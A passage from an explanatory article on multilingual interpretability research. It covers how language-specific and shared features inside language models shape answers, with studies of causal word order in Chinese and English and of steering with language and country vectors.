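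The low scores between languages are partly due to the measure. A link counts as shared only if the features at both ends are the same, so if a random half of the features were shared, only about a quarter of the links could be. The maps also include the early and late layers, where different words have to activate different features. Lindsey and colleagues grouped 27 features as multilingual in the example of "small". Even in this simple case, only 10 of them were influential enough to appear in all three maps, although 20 were active in all three languages. Scoring only the middle layers, in a larger model, would show how much the two studies actually disagree.

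### How shared concepts can lead to different answers

The language of a prompt is a clue to the answer. If someone asks in Russian whether their name is more likely to be Sergey or Bill, Sergey is the better guess. A model can use the same concept of a name in Russian and English and still choose differently, because its features for Russian text add information to the context.

Those features may also make some knowledge easier to use. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) counted active language-specific neurons. In several languages, including Chinese and Korean, more of these neurons were active when the question was about the associated culture. This happened mainly where the models also did better on such questions in the local language, though Spanish was an exception. The paper suggests that these neurons give access to knowledge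 that an English question doesn't fully reach. That is plausible, but the counts don't show that the neurons caused the better answers.

Late layers can also change the content of an answer. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues asked Llama 2, in Japanese, which month the school year starts in Japan. The middle layers favoured "nine", for September, when American schools usually start. Only the later layers favoured "four", for April, the correct answer. LLM-jp's middle layers did not favour "nine" first. April is not a translation of September, so Llama 2's late layers must have changed the answer itself, unless the right answer was already present in a form that the logit lens can't show. If a model failed to make this late correction, it would give a Japanese user the month when American schools start, even if its Japanese was good.

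### Cause and effect in Chinese and English

The order in which a language usually presents information might matter too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say that Chinese writers usually put the cause first, while English writers use both orders. Their paper, *Under the Shadow of Babel*, tested the effect of order with 400 short chains of events in Chinese and English. One reads "Once toaster heats, bread toasts, then aroma spreads", and the model has to give the final result of the toaster heating. A reversed version starts with the aroma and works back to the toaster.

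Attention weights determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In Qwen1.5-1.8B, subjects and the words for "once" and "if" received more attention in Chinese, while verbs and the words "then" and "therefore" received more in English. Reversing the chains also lowered this model's accuracy much more in Chinese than in English. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the eight models.

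| Model | English, cause first | English, reversed | Chinese, cause first | Chinese, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 91.0 | 88.5 | 91.2 | 76.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 95.8 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 81.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 93.2 | 95.5 | 93.5 | 95.5 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 95.5 | 97.0 | 92.2 | 96.2 |

Reversing the chains lowered accuracy in Chinese for only two of the eight models and raised it for the other six. These scores don't support, as a general rule, Wang and colleagues' conclusion that models absorb the word order typical of each language and apply it rigidly, especially in Chinese. The differences in attention may be real, but they don't show that attention caused the errors. To test that, researchers would have to change the attention weights and see whether the answers improve.

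The researchers also found that hidden states in Chinese and English became very similar by the last layers when the model answered correctly in both languages. This fits the idea of shared concepts, but they left out wrong answers, for which the hidden states may converge just as much.

### Changing language and culture directly

Researchers can alter or remove a language feature to test whether it affects only the model's choice of words or also the content. The effect on words is well established. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which altering a small number of features changed the language a model wrote in. *LangFIR* (2026) cites work in which removing such features impaired a model's ability in one language without affecting others.

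For content, the most informative experiment comes from Veselovsky and colleagues, whose questions had one American answer and one from another country. They might ask in which city the user probably lives and offer Chicago and Istanbul. The researchers calculated two kinds of vector from the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B:

- The language vector is the average difference between questions in the local language and the same questions in English.
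- The country vector is the average difference between questions with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey".

They then added each vector to the hidden states while the model answered questions in the local language. The table shows the percentage of answers that fitted the local culture. Guessing would give 50%.

| Country | No vector | Language vector | Country vector |
|---|---|---|---|
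| Bangladesh | 62.8 | 69.6 | 73.9 |
| France | 54.7 | 59.5 | 61.2 |
| Russia | 53.2 | 61.4 | 79.3 |
| Turkey | 55.9 | 65.4 | 76.3 |

The language vector raised the average by about 7 points and the country vector by 16. Language information inside the model therefore affects content, but less than country information does. Stating the country in the prompt worked better still, with 86% to 91% local answers in a similar test. The 7 points may overstate the effect of language alone. The researchers built the language vector only from questions the model had already answered in the local way, so it probably contains some cultural information too. They also report results for the most effective layer and strength.

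Veselovsky and colleagues also offered five options from five countries, because with only two, a vector could simply push the model away from the American answer. The country vector raised the share of Russian answers to Russian questions from 28.6% to 54.2%, but raised the French share only from 23.3% to 30.8%. An average of the other countries' vectors, excluding Russia's, worked just as well for Russian (56.5%). That average contained nothing specific to Russia, so the model must have inferred the country from the language of the question. The vector seems to increase the effect of information that the model already represented but mostly didn't use.

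Another experiment shows where this happens. The researchers copied the hidden state of the last token from a Russian question, whose options were labelled with letters, into the model's processing of the English version, whose options were numbered. When they copied the state around layers 23 to 30, the model became more likely to choose the Russian option, but it answered with that option's number from the English version. The copied state therefore carried a preference for the Russian option without its letter label. The effect in the same layers was stronger when the state came from a question that stated the country.

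*DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) added language vectors to several models in a test of cultural knowledge. Accuracy rose by at most 1.5 points for any one locale, and some settings lowered it. A language vector may help a model choose between an obviously American answer and a local one without helping it recall less familiar facts.

Changing one of a model's values can also change others. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) turned survey questions into dilemmas, such as whether to support replacing religious holidays with elective ones at work. They adjusted three small models along one of two value dimensions, traditional versus secular or survival versus self-expression. Moving a model along one dimension also moved it along the other. A system prompt with a country persona had the same linked effect. All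 the dilemmas were in English, but changing the language might also shift several values together. If a model becomes both more secular and more individualistic in German, the two shifts may not be independent.

### What this explains about models' answers

These experiments help explain why naming a country usually changed answers to value questionnaires more than switching language did. The country and the language affect the same layers, but language is the weaker clue. In an example from Veselovsky and colleagues, GPT-4o said in Japanese that pumpkins are orange, but correctly answered "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

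The separate language features explain how a model can reply in the wrong language and still do the task correctly, as Claude Opus 4.5 often did when users switched to English in the tests by Kim and colleagues. Claude might have kept replying in the earlier language because English is the default output. If other languages depend on strong features of their own, Spanish text earlier in the conversation could outweigh a final message in English. This is a guess, since Lindsey and colleagues studied an older model and didn't test conversations that change language.

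This research leaves many other results unexplained, such as why GPT-4o pairs more items by relation in Chinese while ERNIE pairs fewer, or why Llama requires far more for an hour's wait in Chinese than in English. The interventions also provide little evidence about perception, because they changed names, facts and values, while the tests of sound and word feeling used only probes.

How the languages of the system prompt and the user's message combine inside a model is also unknown. Lindsey and colleagues used sentences in a single language, Veselovsky and colleagues varied the question's language and the stated country, and Dang and colleagues kept everything in English. An experiment could run an open model on all four combinations of English and Spanish system prompts and user messages, and record the language features just before the answer begins. It could then replace the Spanish features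 with English ones, first only on the system prompt's tokens and then only on the user message's tokens. If the first replacement changed the advice but not the reply language, and the second changed the reply language but not the advice, the two parts of the prompt would have separate effects inside the model.
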